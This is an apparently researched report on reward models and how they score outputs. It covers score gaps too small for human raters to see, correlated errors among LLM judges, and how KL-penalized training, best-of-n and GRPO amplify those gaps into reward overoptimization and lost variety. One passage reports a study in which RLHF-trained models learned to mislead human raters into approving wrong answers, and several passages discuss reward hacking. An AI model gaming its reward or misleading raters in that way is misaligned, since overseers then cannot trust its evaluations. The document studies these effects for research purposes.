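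## Can a score gap that people cannot see be real?

A score gap between two outputs that people like equally is an error only if people's votes are the right standard, and votes can miss real differences. One output may be better by too little for a small panel to detect or for any one person to notice, or the other may contain a mistake that raters overlooked. An evaluator could then be right to score them differently.

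### Preferences too weak for a small panel

The weaker a preference is, the more votes it takes to detect. If a share p of people prefer one output, a standard test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the preference with about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × (p − 0.5)²)

independent votes. For a 52/48 preference, that is 7.84 / 0.0016, or 4,900:

| Preference | Bradley-Terry gap | Votes needed |
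|---|---|---|
| 75/25 | 1.10 | 31 |
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 196 |
| 55/45 | 0.20 | 784 |
| 52/48 | 0.08 | 4,900 |
| 51/49 | 0.04 | 19,600 |

Infinity-Chat has 25 votes per pair, but even that is only enough to reliably detect preferences of about 77/23 or stronger. When the votes on a pair in that dataset split evenly, the underlying preference could easily be 55/45.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied the same formula to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Of the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes for a winner, six were closely matched, with neither model getting more than 60% of those votes. The typical split among the six was about 57/43, which takes roughly 500 votes to detect with 90% probability. Visitors called a tie in 11.4% of votes for the median pair and 21.1% for the median closely matched pair, so about four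 in five votes still named a winner when the models were close. Lee concludes that human evaluations are often inconclusive because they collect too few votes, rather than because the models are equal.

These margins are averages over many prompts, and almost no prompt received more than one vote for the same pair of models. A model that wins 52% of votes could be slightly better on every prompt, or much better on some and much worse on others. About 4,900 people would have to read the same two outputs to establish a 52/48 preference between them.

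With so many votes, small flaws in the experiment also matter. If one rater in 25 always picked the output on the left and the rest chose at random, the left output would get 52% of the votes. Randomizing which output appears on the left solves that problem, but raters may still share other influences. Lee calculates that detecting a 55/45 preference with 90% probability takes 1,051 independent votes. If the votes have a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes is enough to reach that probability.

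If people prefer one output to another by only 52% to 48%, the score gap on the Bradley-Terry scale should be about 0.08. A reward model that gives the pair a gap of 1.10, which predicts a 75/25 preference, ranks the outputs correctly but overstates the gap by 1.02.

### Steps too small to notice

Differences too small for a person to notice may still add up to a noticeable one. R. Duncan Luce (1956) described preferences that work this way in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. In his best-known example, which Suzuki (2010) restates in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before, from one cube in the first to five in the last. The person can't tell any cup from the next and so has no preference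 between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

Indifference is therefore not transitive: a person can be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but not between A and C. In Luce's model, a person prefers x to y only if

u(x) > u(y) + t

where u is how good each option is for that person and t is the smallest difference they can notice.

If the threshold is strict, asking more people doesn't help, because everyone whose threshold exceeds the difference is indifferent. An indirect comparison might help. If a person prefers x to a third option z but is indifferent between y and z, then x exceeds z by more than the threshold and y does not, so x must be better than y, even if the person can't tell x and y apart. Researchers could test two apparently equal outputs this way, by comparing each with a series of slightly worse ones.

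The Bradley-Terry model has no threshold below which a difference has no effect, so small differences add up. Fourteen successive improvements, each preferred to the previous version by only 52% of people, produce a final output that 75% prefer to the original. Ignoring every gap that people can't see could therefore mean giving up a large improvement.

But the steps have to go in the right direction. In the coffee example, each extra bit of sugar makes the coffee slightly worse for this person, so 400 changes too small to notice add up to a noticeable loss. The cups differ only in sugar, but outputs can change in many ways at once.

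An evaluator with too much error would often choose the worse output. If the error in its score gaps has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale, it picks the better output of a 52/48 pair only 56% of the time. After 14 such choices, the average net gain is less than two steps if the errors are independent. If the evaluator instead consistently overrates longer outputs, its errors accumulate, and the outputs become noticeably longer without necessarily getting better. People can check which has happened by comparing the first output with the last.

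### Defects that raters miss

People can miss a large difference between two answers. Raters may call the answers equally good because they didn't notice a serious mistake in one of them, and they would no longer do so if someone pointed it out.

In an early demonstration, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*) trained two small models with 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. The rewards were based on human approval or designed to imitate it. People then had three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

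More time might have helped these raters, and newer models may behave differently. The experiment shows that people's approval can be a poor guide to correctness, but not that reward models are a better one. Its reward models were trained on human judgments, and training on their scores made wrong answers more convincing. For the programs, the reward depended on the two simplest tests, because people usually checked programs with a few simple tests. The reward often failed to distinguish programs that looked equally good to raters, even when the full set of tests could.

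More recent evidence shows that automatic evaluators can catch errors that experts miss. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on topics in their own fields. Hidden among them were claims whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Working alone, the experts labeled only 60.8% of these correctly. They then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of an AI agent that had searched the literature:

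| Before the review | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|
| Expert and AI both right | 44.8% |
| Only the AI right | 28.0% |
| Only the expert right | 16.1% |
| Both wrong | 11.2% |

The experts corrected their answer 80% of the time when only the AI was right, but the AI misled them 17% of the time when only they were right. Their accuracy rose to about 80% after this review and to 90.9% after two more reviews with stronger agents.

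Most of the hidden claims contained errors the researchers had planted, so the results mainly measure how well experts and AI detect false claims. An expert who rejected every claim would have scored about 84%. Experts also reconsidered disputed claims during the reviews, and this second look may explain part of the improvement. Still, they accepted correct objections far more often than incorrect ones, so they were not simply accepting whatever the AI argued.

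Evaluators that catch more errors may also raise more false alarms. For *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims from AI news answers that an LLM judge had called false and other experts had called true. In 60% of cases, the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One such claim said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. The 60% includes both clear errors and ambiguous claims, so the share of real errors the experts missed could be much lower. In the other 40%, the judge had no good reason to object.

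*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) found a similar pattern in translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. A panel of LLMs caught 97.4% of the errors that a human reviewer had marked, but the reviewer agreed with only 64.5% of the panel's error flags.

People and LLMs also miss different things. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 found three errors that the human evaluator had missed in cancer research papers, but only one of the four that the human had found. It missed two faulty Venn diagrams, for example. Two other models reported errors that didn't exist.

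Human graders are sometimes clearly better than LLM judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared GPT-4o with the examining committee for a Polish legal qualification. GPT-4o largely overlooked legal and logical weaknesses that the committee had found. It gave the best paper 90 points and a much weaker one 85. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), LLM judges often missed errors in parts of an answer that the answer key did not cover, while people were more sensitive to clinically important errors.

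The best evidence that evaluators can catch defects that people miss comes from systems that look up evidence and explain their verdicts. A reward model gives only a number. A gap between two scores may reflect a real mistake in one output, but the scores don't identify the mistake.

### How to tell a real difference from an arbitrary taste

Researchers can test whether small gaps are meaningful without collecting thousands of votes on every pair. They could take 4,900 pairs on which earlier votes split evenly and ask one new person to judge each. If people chose the higher-scored output 52% of the time, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting this slight agreement. The votes must be new because the researchers used the earlier ones to select the pairs. This test can find weak preferences that people share, but not a defect that everyone overlooks. An evaluator could also pass it by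 sharing a human bias, such as a slight preference for longer answers.

Experts need more time or better evidence to find overlooked defects. Showing them the evaluator's reasons can help, but people can also accept a convincing argument for the wrong answer. Some experts should therefore see equally polished arguments for the lower-scored output. If experts accept both kinds of argument equally often, their agreement with the evaluator is weak evidence that the higher-scored output is better.

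On tasks with checkable answers, researchers can avoid relying on opinion. They can introduce a bug into one of two otherwise identical programs and see which one the evaluator scores higher. They can also run a full set of tests on programs that raters like equally. But the answer key may be wrong, and unless someone checks for this, a correct evaluator can look wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts sorted apparent mistakes by AI models into real model errors, grading errors, and faulty questions or reference answers. Tests of correctness also can't settle matters of taste, such as which of two metaphors about time is better.

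### Why agreement between evaluators is weak evidence

Agreement among several evaluators is stronger evidence that an output is better if they don't tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three evaluators each pick the better of two similar outputs 60% of the time. When all three agree, they are right 77% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time if they always make the same errors.

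LLM judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. This is much better than the roughly 68% for a typical single judge, but far below the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

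Kohli's measure also counts every departure from the human majority as an error. If all nine judges noticed something that most people missed, the measure would count that as a shared error. Researchers can't use agreement alone to tell a shared bias from a real difference. They need another way to check who is right.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that stronger judges can share more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each chose the better response in 91% to 93% of pairs from REWARDBENCH 2. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

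The study doesn't establish why. LLMs often have similar training text and similar later training, which could make them miss the same things. Reward models trained on the same preference data can also share a bias, such as favoring longer outputs, so agreement among more of them would add little evidence.

Changing only the random seed is therefore a weak test. Hossain and colleagues found that a second judge that differed only in its training seed counted as just 0.11 of an independent judge.

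Errors were less correlated when the judges were more varied. Errors by leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with errors by smaller open models, and a panel of 11 judges from both groups was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But the panel's majority vote was right in 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone, because the smaller models were less accurate. Agreement between evaluators would be stronger evidence of a real difference if they were accurate and used different kinds of information, such as a reward model's score and the results of running a program.

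## What does policy optimization do with gaps that people cannot see?

Policy optimization favors the higher-scored output whether the score gap reflects a small real difference or an arbitrary preference. Three common procedures can turn a difference that no reader would notice into a large change in what a model writes.

### Training with a KL penalty

Developers often train a model to maximize

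average score − β × KL distance from the starting model

where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another no longer raises the total. From this condition, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the probability of each output, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

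new probability = constant × starting probability × exp(score / β)

A score gap between two outputs therefore multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(gap / β). Suppose two outputs are equally likely at first and have a gap of 0.2, which corresponds to a 55/45 human preference. At a β of 0.05, the ratio becomes exp(4), or 55 to 1, and the higher-scored output appears 98% of the time that the model produces either one:

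| β | Gap 0.04 (51/49 preference) | Gap 0.2 (55/45) | Gap 1.10 (75/25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 88% | >99.9% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 98% | >99.9% |
| 0.01 | 98% | >99.9% | >99.9% |

At a β of 1, the model reproduces people's choices exactly, because the formula for two equally likely outputs is then the Bradley-Terry formula. A smaller β exaggerates the preference, even if the reward model's gap is correct. Going from 50/50 to 98/2 raises average quality by only about 0.1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, but the model almost stops producing one of two nearly equal outputs. If the 55/45 split comes from conflicting tastes, the 45% of people who prefer the less popular output now get it only 2% of the time.

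Only the ratio of the gap to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Because reward models use different scales, the same β can be a strong penalty for one and a weak penalty for another. The table describes the optimum, and training may stop before reaching it.

### Loss of variety

Many prompts have thousands of acceptable answers. If these answers are equally good and equally likely before training, and their scores differ only by normally distributed error, training multiplies the chance that two samples are the same answer by about exp((error SD / β)²). With an error SD of 0.1, the chance rises 2.7-fold at β = 0.1 and 55-fold at β = 0.05.

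GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings, a policy that fully optimizes the training objective will have low variety. Giving equally good outputs exactly the same score doesn't restore variety because, as the paper points out, the ratio of their probabilities then stays the same. An answer that was ten times as likely as an equally good one before training remains ten times as likely afterward.

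Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, used a reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 chatbot prompts. After training, the average number of meaningfully different answers to a prompt on a separate benchmark fell from 5.28 to 2.08. Some of the lost answers may have been worse than the ones that remained, so small score gaps between equally good answers may explain only part of the fall.

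Training can also reduce variety without any such gaps. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that this will happen when the KL penalty is weak, even if every correct answer gets the same score. A real model can't match the ideal distribution exactly, and concentrating on a few safe answers is one way to be correct more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward fewer answers to the goal of maximizing average reward. It argues that a KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it, and needs careful tuning.

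A persistent preference for familiar text would make the problem worse. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) looked for one in 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct. On average, raters gave higher helpfulness ratings to the response that was more probable under a base model. The estimated effect was 0.57 points of reward for each unit of average log-probability per token, or 0.65 with a second base model. If a reward model learned the smaller effect, a response whose average log-probability was 0.1 higher would gain 0.057 points, and optimization at a β of 0.05 would triple its odds against an otherwise equal response.

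*Verbalized Sampling* describes this preference as a tiebreaker among equally good answers. But the raters had matched the pairs only on correctness. Predictable text may also be clearer, and if so, part of the preference reflects real quality.

### Picking the best of n

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model, but it also favors outputs whose scores are too high. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If 16 outputs are equally good and their scores have an error SD of 0.5, the winner scores about 0.88 above average. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this predicts that 71% of people would prefer it to an output with an average score, but only 50% would.

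When the outputs do differ in quality, and both quality and error follow independent normal distributions, part of the gain is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to

true gain = E[max] × quality variance / SD of the scores

where E[max] is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Animal breeders use the same equation to predict how much of a selected trait the next generation will inherit. With 16 outputs and an error SD of 0.5, it gives:

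| SD of true quality | Gain in score | True gain | Share of the gain that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 80% |

The last column is the reliability of the scores among these outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this kind of shrinkage when they rescored winning summaries with retrained reward models and only 76% of the original margin remained. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) stresses that all of the evaluator's error matters here, not just the part that changes between runs.

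Whether a scoring error persists across runs affects what users see. Suppose a model produces ten equally good metaphors equally often, and a reward model gives each one a different fixed score. Best-of-16 returns the top-scored metaphor whenever it is among the samples, which happens 81% of the time. With an LLM judge whose errors are random on every run, best-of-16 would return each metaphor 10% of the time.

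Selection can also let through harmful changes. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a developer who tests a change to a system and keeps it if the measured effect is positive. A change that lowers performance by one standard deviation of the measurement noise still passes 16% of the time. When it passes, it appears to improve performance by about half a standard deviation on average.

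### Dividing by the group's own spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of outputs for each prompt and converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group SD

Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps updates at a similar size across prompts, but it also removes the size of the gaps:

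| Scores | Group SD | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 5, 5, 1 | 2.83 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 7.02, 7.00, 7.00, 6.98 | 0.014 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

(Developers usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.0001 would change the advantages in the second row by less than 1%.)

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two outputs per prompt, only the sign of the gap remains. The same happens in larger groups if all but one of the scores are equal. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, calculates that one output scoring slightly above seven tied ones gets an advantage of 2.47. A single success in a group with seven failures would get exactly the same advantage.

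When all the outputs in a group get exactly the same score, the group produces no update. In a math training run with right-or-wrong rewards, *PAPO* (2026) found that the share of samples with zero advantage, because their whole group was right or wrong, rose from about 40% to 69%. PAPO treats this as lost training signal, which is correct if some of the right solutions are better than others. But if the outputs are equivalent, there should be no update. A reward model almost never gives exact ties, so it would produce a full-sized update for nearly every such group.

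Dividing by the spread thus gives meaningless gaps more influence relative to real ones. Suppose outputs vary in quality with an SD of 2 on half the prompts and are equivalent on the other half, and the error SD is 0.5 on every prompt. The advantages of the equivalent outputs consist entirely of error. They would be about a quarter as large as those of the other outputs without the division, but are equally large with it. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related result for training updates: for a given amount of noise, the minimum squared error of an update doubles when the variance of the rewards halves.

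The clearest measurement comes from Li and colleagues, who trained the same Llama model with and without the division:

| | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate on general prompts | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Win rate on creative writing prompts | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Different answers per prompt | 2.08 | 2.28 |

The win rates come from GPT-4o's judgments, so they don't establish that people would see an improvement. The division explains little of the lost variety, since the model gave 5.28 different answers before training. On math problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference, which fits the explanation that it does harm by amplifying noise.

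The evidence from image generation is harder to interpret. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator with HPSv2, a reward model that gave very similar scores to similar images. The images became oversaturated, and an automatic score for following the prompt fell from 61.3 to 58.8. With a second reward model, that score rose to 63.6, but the images became unnaturally dark.

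Wang and colleagues attribute the drift to an "illusory advantage" created by dividing tightly clustered scores by their small spread. But a reward model that consistently scores saturated or dark images higher could cause the same drift without the division, only more slowly. Three automatic quality measures not used in training also rose slightly with both reward models. The researchers' own method gave better results, but it also used a different reward model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the division.

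*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that making a misleading reward smaller may not help. Its AI agents received a small bonus for correctly predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed at the task, the bonus could account for nearly all the differences in reward, and dividing by the group's reward spread then enlarged those differences. The resulting advantages peaked at about 7 to 9, with no trend across a tenfold range of bonus sizes, and training collapsed in every case.

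### Redrawn noise and persistent error

An amplified gap does lasting damage mainly if it consistently favors the same kind of output. The KL-regularized optimum depends on each output's average score, so random noise that changes each time an output is scored does not affect it. Error that persists across scorings remains in the average, and the model learns it.

Suppose an evaluator always adds 0.1 to answers with bullet points, and its run-to-run noise has an SD of 0.5. Over k scorings, the bias adds up to 0.1 × k, while the noise typically adds up to only about 0.5 × √k. The two are equal after 25 scorings, but after 2,500 the bias is ten times as large. The bias has many chances to accumulate because bullet points can appear in answers to almost any prompt, even though long answers rarely recur word for word.

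Policy optimization can take a long time to average out noise in rewards. In *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) randomly reversed some of the right-or-wrong rewards in math training. Reversing 10% of them slowed GRPO considerably, and when 20% were reversed, the model learned almost nothing in the first 100 steps.

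Dividing by the spread of rewards within each group probably contributed. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, they should produce no update. But when each reward has a 20% chance of being reversed, at least one wrong answer is marked correct 83% of the time, and training then pushes the model toward it. These updates have no consistent direction, so they would mostly cancel out over a long enough run, but 100 steps were evidently too few.

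### When error lowers quality

Persistent error doesn't always make outputs worse. The result depends on how often extreme errors occur and whether they are related to quality.

Optimization still improves quality if error is independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that expected quality then rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. For normal distributions, the gain follows the best-of-n formula, with √(2 × KL distance) in place of E[max]. At a KL distance of 2, with an SD of 0.5 for both quality and error, the score rises by 1.41 and quality by 0.71. Half of the score gain comes from error, but people still get better outputs. If people find the outputs equivalent, the entire gain comes from error,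 and average quality stays the same while variety falls.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a deployed system whose developers changed the prompt instead of the model's weights. One revision adopted an LLM judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

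Heavy-tailed error, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, can remove the gain. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's outputs has a flaw that the reward model mistakenly scores at 1,000. A model that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10, at a KL distance of 0.08 from the starting model. The other 99% of its outputs are no better than before. If scores were normally distributed with an SD of 1, the same rise would take a KL distance of 50. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed error, there are always models that get arbitrarily high scores at almost no KL distance but are no better than the starting model. Their proof doesn't show that training would find these models.

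Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the scores of the two reward models they tested, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. Using the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL distance of about 13. Their search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and both reward models are now old.

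Light-tailed error can still lower quality if it tends to favor worse outputs. For jointly normal quality and error, the best-of-n formula becomes

true gain = E[max] × (quality variance + covariance of quality and error) / SD of the scores

Picking the highest-scoring output lowers quality on average when the correlation between quality and error is below −(quality SD / error SD). With a quality SD of 1.0 and an error SD of 0.5, the correlation would have to be below −2, which is impossible. But if the outputs are nearly equivalent, with a quality SD of 0.2 and the same error SD, a correlation below −0.4 is enough. At −0.6, picking the best of 16 raises the score by 0.73 and lowers quality by 0.09. A tendency to overrate worse outputs can therefore make selection harmful among outputs of similar quality, even if it would not when quality varies widely.

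KL-regularized training can do the same. Suppose people prefer a concise answer to a padded one by 52% to 48%, but a reward model scores the padded answer 0.2 higher. At a β of 0.05, a model that started by producing both equally often would end up producing the padded one 98% of the time. The average loss in quality is about 0.04 on the Bradley-Terry scale, too small for most people to notice, but a model can pick up many such habits.

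Other researchers have measured drops in quality under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these drops happen because error is linked to bad features. The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, so quality should have kept rising if the error were independent. They did not test this explanation, and they note that other reward models may have heavier tails.

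## How does human-rated quality change as the score is pushed up?

As optimization against a reward model gets stronger, output quality usually rises at first and may later fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, reports the classic measurements of this pattern.

### Curves drawn by a model

Measuring precise curves would have required many human votes, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the output it scored higher as preferred. They used most of these labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model against a smaller model's score, called the proxy score, and checked the results with the large model's score, called the gold score.

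Two formulas fitted the gold scores well. In both, d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Here *a* reflects how fast quality rises at first, and *b* reflects how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

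Under both formulas, an overoptimized model can still be better than the original, because quality declines for a long way past its peak before returning to its starting level. The gain falls back to zero at four times the KL distance of the peak with best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further in KL distance than best-of-n did for the same gain, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL distance to compare the two methods. A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the model moved but did not raise the gold score at a given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

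They also point out that normally distributed error can't explain the decline if the error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues later proved this for light-tailed error in general.

These curves can't show what people would notice, because the gold score also comes from a model. It reflects differences too small for any reader to see, so people might stop seeing improvement well before the peak, or not see a decline until some time after it. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture, GPT-3. If both give higher scores for a feature that people don't value, more of that feature would count as a real gain.

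The same rise and fall appears in training without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and similar methods adjust a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on summarization, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. When the KL constraint was weak, quality often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Quality was again measured with a model, as how often GPT-4 rated the outputs better than summaries written by people.

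### How preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues saw higher gold scores with more preference data but found no simple formula for the effect. Their reward models were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

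σ × √min(log M, K)

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality among the outputs, M is the number of comparisons, and K is the largest KL distance the developer allows.

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. When K is small, the model stays too close to its starting point to concentrate on the best outputs. M limits the gain because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different outputs. In the paper's theoretical model, each output's quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution, so the comparisons provide no information about any other outputs. Even a developer who knew the exact quality of all 2M outputs could only pick the best of them. The expected value of the best of N normal draws grows very slowly, as √(2 × log N).

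Once K exceeds roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons, a larger K lets the model move further, but the data are no longer enough to identify which outputs are better. More data then helps only a little. If the gain is proportional to √log M, increasing M from 100,000 to a million raises the gain by about 10%.

The gain is also proportional to σ, so more data or more optimization cannot improve quality much when the outputs are already nearly equivalent.

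Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled between 600 and 300,000 pairs, which they used to train proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, used a proxy to select among them, and recorded the highest average gold score at any strength of selection.

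For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variance in these peak scores, log M explained 99.0%, the square root of M explained 80.3%, and M itself explained 57.1%. The advantage of the square root of log M was clearer for the larger proxies. When random noise changed a third of the labels, it explained slightly less of the variance, 94.7% to 96.3%, and log M fit marginally better for the smallest proxy. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns to more data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

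It also doesn't directly test the theory's explanation. None of the responses to the new prompts had appeared in the comparisons, so the proxies had to generalize from other outputs. The theory treats this generalization only in a simplified way. The formula describes the peak but not how far quality falls beyond it. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

### Predicting the gain from people's ratings

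Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use ratings from people. Their method, PACE, needs a set of outputs that each have a proxy score and at least two human ratings. From these it predicts how much average human-rated quality will rise under gentle optimization:

predicted gain = A × √d + B × d

In this formula, d is the KL distance itself, not its square root.

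A measures how well the proxy score tracks human ratings. It equals √2 times the correlation between the two, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. If the correlation is 0.4 and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, A is 0.57, and the first term adds 0.18 points at a KL distance of 0.10. For nearly equivalent outputs, with a correlation of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the first term adds only 0.009 points at the same distance. Spreading the proxy scores further apart doesn't change either result.

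B corrects the prediction as more weight moves to the highest-scored outputs. If those outputs are no better than ones with fairly high scores, B is negative and the gain starts to level off. The curve then has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve. But Choi and colleagues warn that a negative B indicates slowing gains near the starting point and doesn't predict an eventual decline.

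They tested PACE on existing ratings of summaries, translations and stories. In three tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy score and other people's ratings as the check. In the fourth, GPT-4o's scores for summaries were the proxy. PACE estimated A and B from 30% of the outputs and predicted the gain on the rest. At a KL distance of 0.10, the average errors were:

| Material and proxy | Actual gain | Error, PACE | Error, A only | Error, reliability only |
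|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.151 |
| Translations, one rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.623 |
| Stories, one rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 |

The materials use different rating scales, so errors can be compared only within a row. PACE did best throughout, although A alone did nearly as well for stories. More flexible statistical methods that used the same information did about as well as PACE.

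The reliability-based method predicts the gain in human-rated quality using only how much the human ratings and proxy scores vary, and it assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to quality. With GPT-4o as the proxy, the method's average error was more than twice the actual gain, so predicting no gain would have been more accurate. When Choi and colleagues shuffled the proxy scores, the actual gain fell to about zero, but the method still predicted a large gain.

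Averaged over many summaries, the gain from GPT-4o's scores was 0.068 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is probably too small for a reader to notice in any one summary. The test only gave more weight to existing summaries with higher scores.

PACE covers only mild optimization. Its tests focus on KL distances up to 0.10, and even picking the better of two outputs usually corresponds to a distance of about 0.19.

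Choi and colleagues also used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 968 pairs labeled by a reward model. A second reward model, rather than people, checked the quality. They measured the gain by reweighting 32 existing candidates per prompt according to the trained model's probabilities. The gain was 0.021, about half of the 0.042 that ideal reweighting would have produced at the same KL distance. PACE's average error in predicting the gain was 0.017, only a little better than the 0.021 from predicting no gain. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that PACE can predict the quality people would see after training.

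### Errors among the best outputs

Strong optimization concentrates on the highest-scored outputs, so scoring errors there should matter most. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive this result for training with a KL penalty. They measure an output's quality by its rank among the starting model's outputs, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and assume that the proxy scores cover the same range. When the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, training gives the highest-scored tenth of outputs 63% of the probability.

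How much these errors reduce quality depends on how many of the top outputs the proxy ranks wrongly. At a β of 0.1, optimizing against a perfect proxy produces outputs that beat the starting model's 90% of the time. If the proxy reverses the order of the best tenth, the win rate is still 89%. As β approaches zero and optimization gets stronger, this win rate approaches 90%, compared with 100% for a perfect proxy. If the proxy reverses the order of the best half, increasing optimization eventually cancels the whole gain.

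Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. The best output and one at the 90th percentile have different ranks even if no reader would care which one they got. If people find the top tenth of outputs equivalent, reversing their order doesn't lower the quality people get, though the model's outputs may become less varied.

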